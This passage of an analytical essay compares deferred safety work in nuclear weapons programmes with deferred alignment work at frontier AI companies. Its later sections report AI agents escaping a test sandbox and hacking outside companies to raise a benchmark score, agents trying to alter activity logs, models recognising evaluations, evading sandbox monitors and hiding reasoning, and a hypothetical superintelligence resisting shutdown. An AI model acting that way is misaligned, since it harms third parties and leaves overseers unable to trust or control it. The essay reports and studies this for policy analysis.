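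Naval Reactors put off its own cleanup too. Until 2019, its money for demolishing old facilities shared an account with other infrastructure money, and the office often spent it on other projects. At pre-2018 funding levels, the planned demolition would have taken more than 100 years. The office also made the work slow and expensive by applying strict radiation controls, suited to working facilities, to buildings it was about to demolish. It has since handed most of the demolition to the Department of Energy's cleanup office, which took down the first submarine prototype for about $117 million, compared with an earlier inflation-adjusted estimate of $870 million. If the remaining projects go as planned, work once estimated at $5.8 billion will cost about $1 billion and finish by 2035.

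### Which cause made the difference?

| Programme | Urgency | Secrecy | Self-regulation | Who faced the most radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Wartime, then Cold War production targets | Release records hidden until 1986 | Yes | Workers, and people downwind and downstream |
| Mayak | Catching up with the United States | Plant missing from maps until 1989 | Yes | Workers, and villagers who drank from the river |
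| Windscale | A bomb by 1952 | Weapons work secret, but the fire became public | Yes, until after the fire | Workers, and people near the site |
| Naval reactors | Cold War demand for submarines | Reactor designs secret | Yes | Crews |

All four programmes were urgent, secret and self-regulated, so these conditions alone cannot explain why their results differed so much. The conditions may still have been important, since all four programmes put something off and the table contains no open, unhurried, independently regulated weapons programme to compare them with.

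The last column varies more, which fits the idea that organisations take better care when their own people would suffer from a failure. But what happened to Mayak's workers is a serious objection to a simple version of this idea. They received enormous radiation doses and lived with their families in a closed city five to ten kilometres from the plant, yet the managers went on overexposing them for years. Having its own people near a hazard makes an organisation more careful only if their safety matters to whoever sets the schedule. An American submarine crew was expensive to train and losing one would have been a public disaster for the Navy, whereas the Soviet government could hide what happened at Mayak.

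A comparison within the naval programme is more convincing than any comparison between countries, because it holds the organisation constant. The same office, with the same secrecy and power to write its own rules, kept strict standards for reactors with crews beside them but put off dealing with its disused buildings. Some of that delay was sensible. One of the most expensive structures left to demolish, a steel sphere 225 feet across in New York, poses little risk to anyone. But a laboratory site in Pennsylvania has contaminated soil that could threaten nearby water, and the office did not give it top priority until 2025.

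Four cases are too few to measure how much each cause contributed. The naval programme had one long-serving head, one accountable office, crews who worked beside the reactor and a much cleaner technology, so nobody can say which of these kept its debt small. The cases also influenced one another. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union hurried because the Americans already had the bomb. France and China also built their own plutonium plants, and may or may not fit the pattern.

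## Is alignment work being deferred in the race to build frontier AI?

Frontier AI companies are deferring some alignment work. OpenAI dissolved an alignment team it had promised a fifth of its computing power, and Anthropic, citing its competitors, withdrew a promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. The largest gap is scientific, because nobody knows how to make sure that a system more capable than its developers will behave well in situations they cannot test, and the companies are working towards such systems anyway.

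Evidence of deferral would include a company cutting planned safety work, shortening its tests, or loosening a commitment because a rival had not made the same one. In each case the company puts off work it could do now. It is weaker evidence if a company keeps scaling, which means training models with more and more computing power, while its own researchers call the safety problem unsolved, because the missing method may not exist yet. Safety work finished on time, costly pauses, and models that behave better than their predecessors would count against deferral. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, from people who have left them, or from the few outsiders who can test new models early.

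### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years. The promise didn't include computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

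The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune magazine then reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share of computing power. That August a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had left.

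This is the clearest case of a frontier company planning alignment work and then cutting it, though OpenAI did not stop alignment research altogether. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which wrote out its intermediate steps before answering. Developers can read this text, known as a chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to do something it should not. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, OpenAI tried not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that the model would have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. OpenAI also hid the text from users from the start, when this was easy to do, mainly to avoid later pressure to make it presentable and partly to stop other companies from training on it.

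### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, while GPT-4's testers had about six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. According to The Decoder, the safety framework OpenAI updated that month combined automated tests with in-depth reviews.

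Both accounts can be true. Software can run thousands of known checks overnight, but it is less likely to discover a danger nobody thought to check for. The time saved may therefore have come mostly from shortening open-ended testing.

Safety documents were sometimes late or missing too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which reports safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies may have run all their tests, but outsiders could not check without the documents.

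Disclosure has improved since then. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, devotes more than 60 pages to the danger of misaligned models alone. A long report doesn't prove that a company's models are safe, but it gives critics specific claims to challenge.

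### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

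On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Semafor cited an executive who had told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth that year. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it gave up the promise because it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for.

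For each dangerous capability, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ greatly for AI systems that could automate AI research. The proposed industry standard calls for security strong enough to stop even attackers backed by leading states from causing a catastrophe with a stolen or altered model. It also calls for a strong argument that a model has not acquired dangerous goals in training, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review. These are steps towards the standard, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

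The difference between the lists is safety debt as Wallich and Douglas define it. The table is close to the written register they want developers to keep, whereas Hanford's managers published nothing similar.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a competitor clause since April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

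OpenAI keeps its requirements until a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic promises to follow its industry-wide standard only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. One careless competitor could therefore be enough to lower the standard at both companies. The collective argument is reasonable up to a point, since a pause by one company does little good if another takes its place. But every company in the race, including the careless one, can make the same argument.

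Anthropic has also set itself public goals, which it describes as less binding than commitments. One, set in February 2026, was to build an internal system that could match all the outsiders in its reward programme combined at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months early. This goal concerned misuse by people, and Anthropic already had a technical path in mind. Alignment has no equally clear path, so finishing this project early is weak evidence of progress on alignment.

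### The statements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, but he did not say that OpenAI should already have stopped.

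Pachocki separates goal alignment, or trying to do the task at hand, from value alignment, or acting on good principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He regards value alignment as the more important in the long run. Developers have two main ways to train it:

- They can reward a model for acting in line with written principles. This works well on average, but it depends on how many situations the training covers and how well the model extends the lesson to others.
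- They can draw on the good behaviour already present in the text a model first learns from. Further training on very hard objectives can wear this away, because the model may learn to bend good-sounding reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal.

No satisfactory theory predicts when either method will fail. Pachocki doubts that researchers will find one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI, and OpenAI's plans rely on that help.

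He also acknowledged that OpenAI directs its research towards AI systems that improve themselves because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he stressed that he was not endorsing a great acceleration as the right choice for researchers collectively. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was defence against other dangerous AI, and he warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

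Two days after the essay, Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Parekh (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report in the newsletter *AI*, gives Coxon's estimate that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that work was not clearly on track to solve it. He was already very worried about later models in November 2025, when he called most current ones "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published under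 his username (evhub, 2025).

Coxon accuses the companies of a reckless choice, while Hubinger mostly describes an unsolved problem. Both can be right, because a company can try its best to solve the problem and still be reckless to keep building frontier AI.

The companies' warnings warrant some suspicion. Pachocki suggested that outside auditors could help enforce safety standards, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. This criticism applies more to OpenAI's lobbying than to Pachocki's technical judgement. OpenAI would also be unlikely to invent an admission that monitoring is getting worse, since it hurts the company's case for releasing its models.

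### Voluntary pauses

The companies have sometimes slowed down. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. (A September Axios report dates the incident to August, but OpenAI had already disclosed it in July.) Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was still pausing some model work on 26 August and had delayed Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

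Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed a petition for an international framework to pace it, saying that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

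On 30 November Anthropic nevertheless unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes principles for legislation.

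Anthropic could therefore still pause after withdrawing that promise. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and holding back a release is a smaller step than halting training. Holding back a release protects the public from a new product, but the company can still develop the next one and use it internally.

### Are the newer models better aligned?

OpenAI and Anthropic both give reassuring accounts of their newest models. Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and the first model to benefit from some long-planned advances, but his essay includes no measurement.

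In November Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5.2 as posing a low risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings. Its August report on an earlier model, Mythos 5, suggests how the company argues for such a rating. The report concludes that a severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four arguments that draw on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed bad training, a review of the actual training, and direct tests of the model. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can make a strong case together only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Sandia's engineers faced the same difficulty when one fire could heat both of a warhead's strong links.

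A model's ability to recognise tests could be such a common cause. It would weaken both the evidence from the model's own tests and the evidence from experience with earlier models, which rests partly on tests. Anthropic says in the report's list of limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more aware of their situation than its other recent models, and it acknowledged that awareness of being tested affects its confidence in a model's safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, published its own findings on 2 December. In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini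 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice it made. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how such awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

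The objection matters because a low overall failure rate can hide a much higher one in runs where the model doesn't suspect a test. In an extreme case, a model might suspect a test in 96 of 100 runs and behave well in all of those, but misbehave in three of the other four. Its overall failure rate would be 3 percent, but its failure rate when it suspects nothing would be 75 percent. No published result shows that Mythos 5.2 is like this. Its suspicions may make no difference, or it may act worse when it believes that nothing real is at stake. A low failure rate alone doesn't show which of these three possibilities is true.

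Monitoring a model at work can catch bad behaviour that a test missed, but AISI found that the newer models are also harder to monitor. One of its tests used simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach.

| What the test measured | Earlier models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problem solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
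| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model whose developer AISI did not name) |

The maths result matters because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot read steps the model never writes down. In the sandbox test, the monitor had access only to the model's actions. The 45 percent figure is alarming, but AISI had asked the model to escape and was testing a version with its safeguards switched off. Even so, the model refused in 64 percent of all runs, and the 45 percent figure excludes those runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

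Newer models were better than older ones at omitting particular content from their written reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models omit content this way in ordinary use.

The developers report a similar decline. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its previous models, and OpenAI reported a marked fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their activity. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent testing organisation, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

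Pachocki gives three causes for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and because developers have to supervise those messages, it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models have also become better at controlling their reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. All three changes come from making models more capable and more useful. A company can therefore fall behind on monitoring just by improving its product, even if it cancels no safety projects.

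AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when a model needs long reasoning to do harm or cannot easily hide what it is doing. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties oversight depends on were weakening faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) identifies the underlying problem as the fact that "Alignment is not solved".

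### How much is deferral?

One way to separate deferred work from unsolved problems is to ask what a company could finish if it stopped training new models for six months. It could give testers months instead of days and write rules it still lacks. In September 2026, for example, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents and that it was "not alone in this". Neither writing such a policy nor acting on warnings requires a scientific discovery. OpenAI concluded in its review of the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

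Six extra months might help much less with the central problem. The company would still need a good reason to trust a model that can recognise when it is being tested and can reason without writing its reasoning down. A theory of how trained values carry over to new situations could provide that reason. More money and time would improve the odds of finding one, but nobody knows by how much.

Developers can postpone safety research even when no solution exists yet. Before 1972 Sandia had no reliable way to keep a burning warhead safe, but it could probably have begun the research sooner. Similarly, OpenAI's Superalignment team might have found nothing useful in four years, even with the fifth of the company's computing capacity it had been promised. But OpenAI gave the team less than that, and so postponed research it had thought deserved the full share.

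On this evidence, most of the alignment gap exists because the problem is unsolved, and missing policies and shortened tests account for only a small part. Dividing the gap more precisely would require knowing how much each company spends on alignment and on making its models more capable. OpenAI's 2023 promise is one of the few such figures the companies have published, and it describes planned rather than actual spending.

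The companies alone decide whether to keep scaling and how capable their models become before anyone solves alignment, though they did not choose for the problem to be unsolved. Pachocki, Coxon and Hubinger disagree about how responsibly the companies are behaving, but none of them claims that a solution is ready.

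## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison is strongest for the people and institutions involved. In both races, builders have accepted risks out of fear of a rival, written most of their own safety rules, and put outsiders in danger. The comparison is much weaker for the hazards. Nuclear waste cannot copy itself or detect an inspection, as an AI system might, and engineers knew far more about containing it than anyone yet knows about aligning AI. A few of the differences make deferring safety work less worrying in AI, but the largest make it more worrying.

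### What the analogy is good for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She found that they address four problems:

- **Early development:** how scientists and governments handled the bomb, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first proposals for international control.
- **International security:** whether ideas such as deterrence carry over. One proposal is that rival states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.
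- **International institutions:** whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
- **Domestic safety rules:** what AI regulators can learn from the oversight, liability law and incident reporting of nuclear power.

Critics object that the two technologies differ too much for such lessons to carry over, but Hatz replies that a difference can be instructive. For example, the IAEA accounts for physical material, and nobody can account for software that way. Many scholars therefore advise against copying the agency, and some have looked for something physical to control instead, such as the advanced chips AI systems need. Hatz also credits the analogy with making radical proposals respectable, since the United States proposed in 1946 that an international body should run all dangerous nuclear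 activities.

The work in her review most relevant to safety debt is the philosopher Toby Ord's 2022 study of the bomb's development. Some people have proposed leaving AI safety work until just before very powerful systems arrive, which makes sense only if the leading developer will have time to do it then. Ord pointed out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. He argued that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have very little time for the postponed work.

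Nuclear waste and cleanup appear in neither Hatz's review nor the titles of the works she cites. Researchers have mostly looked for lessons in bombs, treaties and power stations, although the plants that made the plutonium left a much fuller record of what deferred safety work costs. But the nuclear age happened only once, so researchers cannot compare those costs with what they would have been under more cautious managers.

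### Objections to the "Manhattan Project" label

American officials often compare AI development with the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a congressional commission called in 2024 for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025, while visiting Oak Ridge, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". His department is still building a plant there to deal with mercury from the 1950s.

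Many critics of the "Manhattan Project" label for AI begin with ownership. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February. Several said the label hides the most important fact about AI today, that the US government is not its main builder and cannot manage it through central secrecy or direct control. Companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Zhang, in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, sees the US government as just another customer. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a large national programme but think the Apollo programme is a better model because it involved the whole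 of society.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, finds the analogy falsely comforting because people remember the nuclear arms race as something that governments managed and the West won. He also thinks it leaves out the role of money, which he sums up as "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, says that arms-race talk makes any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic.

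These are good objections to the label as a description of who builds and funds AI, but they matter less for safety debt. The weapons complex accumulated most of its debt after 1945, when private contractors operated the plants and production targets created the urgency.

### Fear of a rival

Fear of a rival is the strongest parallel. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, had compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Similarly, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a chance of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was losing to an adversary (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).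 In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), Tallarita read Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to learn why its makers kept going, and found their reasons "eerily similar" to those of AI developers.

China may be less determined to win an AI race than people fear. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They cite research that traces the story of a race almost entirely to American sources. In the nuclear case, the bomb's first advocates feared that Germany would build one, but Germany never came close, and it surrendered two months before the first American test. The Hanford site kept producing plutonium after the surrender. An exaggerated fear can cause as much haste as an accurate one, so doubts about China's intentions weaken the case for hurrying but not the comparison with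 the nuclear race.

### Stopgaps that last

Hanford's wartime tanks were supposed to last 20 years, but workers were still pumping waste out of them after almost 60. AI safety may have similar stopgaps. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text first and work on its values afterwards, then add filters and monitors to catch what that later training missed.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) compares adding values to a model after its initial training to the design of early nuclear reactors. Designers of the first reactors concentrated on getting energy from fission at all, and they relied on added safety devices to control the weaknesses of the design. Later engineers learned from disasters to make the reactor itself safe. The paper proposes that developers likewise build values into a model from the first text it learns from.

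Added safety devices have a better record in the nuclear case than this account suggests. The filters at Windscale were added late to a flawed design, and they greatly limited the harm from the fire of 1957. But the people who insisted on them knew exactly what the filters had to catch, whereas AI developers are less sure what a monitor should look for.

It is too early to say whether AI's stopgaps will last as long as Hanford's. Companies replace their models within months, which gives them frequent chances to change methods, whereas Hanford had to rely on each tank for decades. But a company can also reuse a weak method in its next model, as Hanford did when it built 85 more single-shell tanks after the war.

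### Harm to outsiders

The public has little say in what AI companies build, much as Hanford's neighbours had no say in what the site released. Gibbons compares a chief executive's power to release a model with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The main difference she sees is that the harm from a model would come later, through the people who misuse it.

AI development has already harmed outsiders on a small scale. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test in which these companies had no part.

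In the worst case, a misaligned AI system would harm its developers along with everyone else. Like a submarine crew, they share the danger, which ought to make them careful. So far this has not stopped the companies from scaling, although some of their own researchers think AI could kill everyone. Mayak's managers also shared the danger and were not careful.

### Who sets the limits?

Frontier AI companies set most of their own safety limits, as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, regard this as a break with nuclear practice. They take as their model Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide whether to accept it. He recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per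 million people for nuclear power.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes capping the existential risk that each frontier AI company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). That comes to about 11 percent a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, one company at the cap would expose each person to a yearly risk of death more than 1,000 times Starr's limit. The proposal would at least have outside assessors judge the risk.

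Khlaaf and Myers West's account of the Cold War fits nuclear power stations better than weapons plants. The AEC never asked Hanford's neighbours how much iodine-131 they would accept, and a Pentagon official set the 1968 limits on warhead accidents. When AI companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, they follow the weapons complex's example quite closely.

Federal law let the AEC keep other regulators out. AI companies lack that advantage and are subject to lawsuits and to new rules in California and the European Union. But an outside regulator doesn't guarantee safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares frontier AI with nuclear power rather than with the arms race, cites research on Japanese regulation before the 2011 Fukushima accident. The rules encouraged what the researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and serious problems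 persisted while everyone complied on paper.

### Secrecy

AI companies are much less secretive than the weapons complex was. Rendall and colleagues write that AI development does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, although they expect racing to increase secrecy. Nobody outside the AEC could inspect a plutonium plant. AI companies publish long safety reports, and anyone can test a chatbot once it is released. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

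Outsiders know least about the models that companies use internally. These models can do harm even if no customer uses them, as OpenAI's agents did during a test. METR carried out a trial review of internal agents with four of the leading developers and reported on it in May 2026, according to the trade news site Forkast. Such access depends on the companies' cooperation. Government testing is also only partly open. Britain's AI Security Institute published its December results on monitoring but did not name the developer of one of the models.

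In one respect, AI companies can keep secrets more easily than the government could. A local newspaper obtained Oak Ridge's mercury figures through the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act covers only federal agencies, so reporters have no similar right to see an AI company's internal test results. But AI researchers can resign and criticise their employers in public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. A Hanford engineer who revealed the site's releases could have gone to prison.

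Secrecy can also damage the decisions of the organisation that keeps the secrets. In one of the works Hatz reviewed, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe concluded from the early nuclear years that secrecy can badly harm an organisation's deliberations and the trust rivals need to cooperate.

### A debt nobody can price

The most important difference is in scientific knowledge. Hanford's engineers had no proven way to dispose of the waste permanently, but they knew how to build better, double-shell tanks, which would have given them decades to find a permanent solution. Nobody has an equivalent interim measure for an AI system more capable than its developers, except perhaps waiting to build it.

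The lack of known solutions makes AI companies less blameworthy for the safety gap, but it also makes the gap more dangerous. The Department of Energy can at least estimate the cost of its deferred work, however badly, and pay for some of it each year. An AI company that finally decides to do the safety work it deferred may find that no solution exists. It could pause to do research, but the extra time helps only if the research produces protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

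Waiting could also make alignment easier, so the deferred work would shrink. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this argument in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against racing. Researchers may learn more from systems close to the ones they will eventually have to align, because results from weaker systems might not carry over. More capable systems could also do some of the research. Delay offered no such benefit at Hanford, where operators made the waste more chemically complicated by mixing it. The argument's weakness, which Ord identified, is that the best tools may arrive when the least time remains.

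### Hazards that act and spread

Deferring safety costs is more worrying in AI than in the nuclear weapons race. Nuclear waste can spread, but it does not behave differently when tested. Frontier models often recognise tests, and Rendall and colleagues note that they sometimes adapt their behaviour, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than a clean water sample. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people not to turn it off.

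Klyman and Piliero write that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, and that further training can easily and cheaply remove its safeguards. Plutonium, by contrast, is hard to make, which gave governments something to guard. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no such ingredient, and that computing power is the closest equivalent.

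A developer that controls every copy of a model can retrain it or withdraw it, whereas Hanford's operators could not recover the liquid waste they had poured into the soil. This is a reason to worry less about ordinary faults in AI, and it lets developers learn from some mistakes that would have been reckless to risk at a separation plant.

Withdrawing an AI system does not undo all of its effects. *AI Debris* (2026) gives the example of a company that drops a biased hiring tool but keeps using screening criteria the tool produced. Those criteria are far easier to fix than contaminated groundwater. Fixing an AI system's problems would be more expensive if *From Model Training to Model Raising* is right that values have to be part of training from the start, because correcting a badly aligned model could then mean training a new one from scratch.

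### Companies, customers and markets

Deferring safety work is more worrying in one respect when private companies do it, because they can fail. The United States government backed the weapons complex, which could not go bankrupt or lose its customer to a competitor, and the government that ordered the plutonium still exists to pay for the cleanup. A failed AI company could leave its deferred safety work to people who never agreed to take it on, and its models might pass to creditors or a buyer with less interest in safety.

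It also makes stopping harder. In 1964 President Johnson could announce that the country needed less plutonium, and the reactors began to close. No one person can do the same for AI, which has several competing developers in at least two countries. Much more money is also at stake. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. According to Axios, in July 2026 about 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and a record one-third of the country's wealth depended on those shares. Tooze reports a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

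Customers can also push an AI company towards safety, because a model that does what its users intend is a better product. Hanford lacked this incentive, since containing waste did not improve its plutonium. A disaster could hurt the whole AI industry, and Just Security has compared this risk to the damage that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. RAND, a policy research organisation, describes managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries, which suggests that careful countries could gain an advantage.

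This incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice. A company loses business if its model ignores instructions or deletes files, so it will probably fix such problems without a regulator. Customers cannot see how a future model would behave with far more power than it has now, and they are unlikely to pay extra for work on that question. Hanford likewise cut its iodine releases quickly and left the tank waste for later.

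### When the debt falls due

The harm from deferred safety work at Hanford has emerged slowly. Congress has had time to hold hearings, courts have ruled on who must regulate the waste, and the cleanup has gone on since 1989. A sudden loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to respond in these ways. The risk of harm while safety work is left undone would then matter far more than the cost of doing the work later, because no later spending could repair the harm. An accidental explosion at Goldsboro would have been just as sudden, so nuclear warheads are a better comparison for this danger than Hanford's waste tanks.

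AI may not cause harm in one sudden event, as a nuclear bomb does. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writing for a Federation of American Scientists meeting, suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and could instead spread gradually, as electricity did. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares the danger to nuclear winter, the long cooling and famine that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the blasts themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect several different catastrophic risks, some of which could arise long after the first highly capable systems.

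A gradual process would leave more time for correction, but people would have to use that time. Rendall and colleagues observe that decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence could never fail. They fear that early success with alignment could make people equally complacent about AI.

The last column of the table compares deferral in AI with deferral in the weapons complex.

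| Feature | Parallel or difference | Effect in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival | Strong parallel | About as worrying |
| Temporary fixes that last | Moderate parallel | Less worrying if new models bring better methods |
| Harm to outsiders | Strong parallel | About as worrying |
| Self-regulation | Fairly strong parallel | Slightly less worrying, since companies cannot shut out regulators |
| Secrecy | Weak parallel so far | Less worrying, except for internal models |
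| Unsolved science | Large difference | More worrying, unless waiting makes the work much easier |
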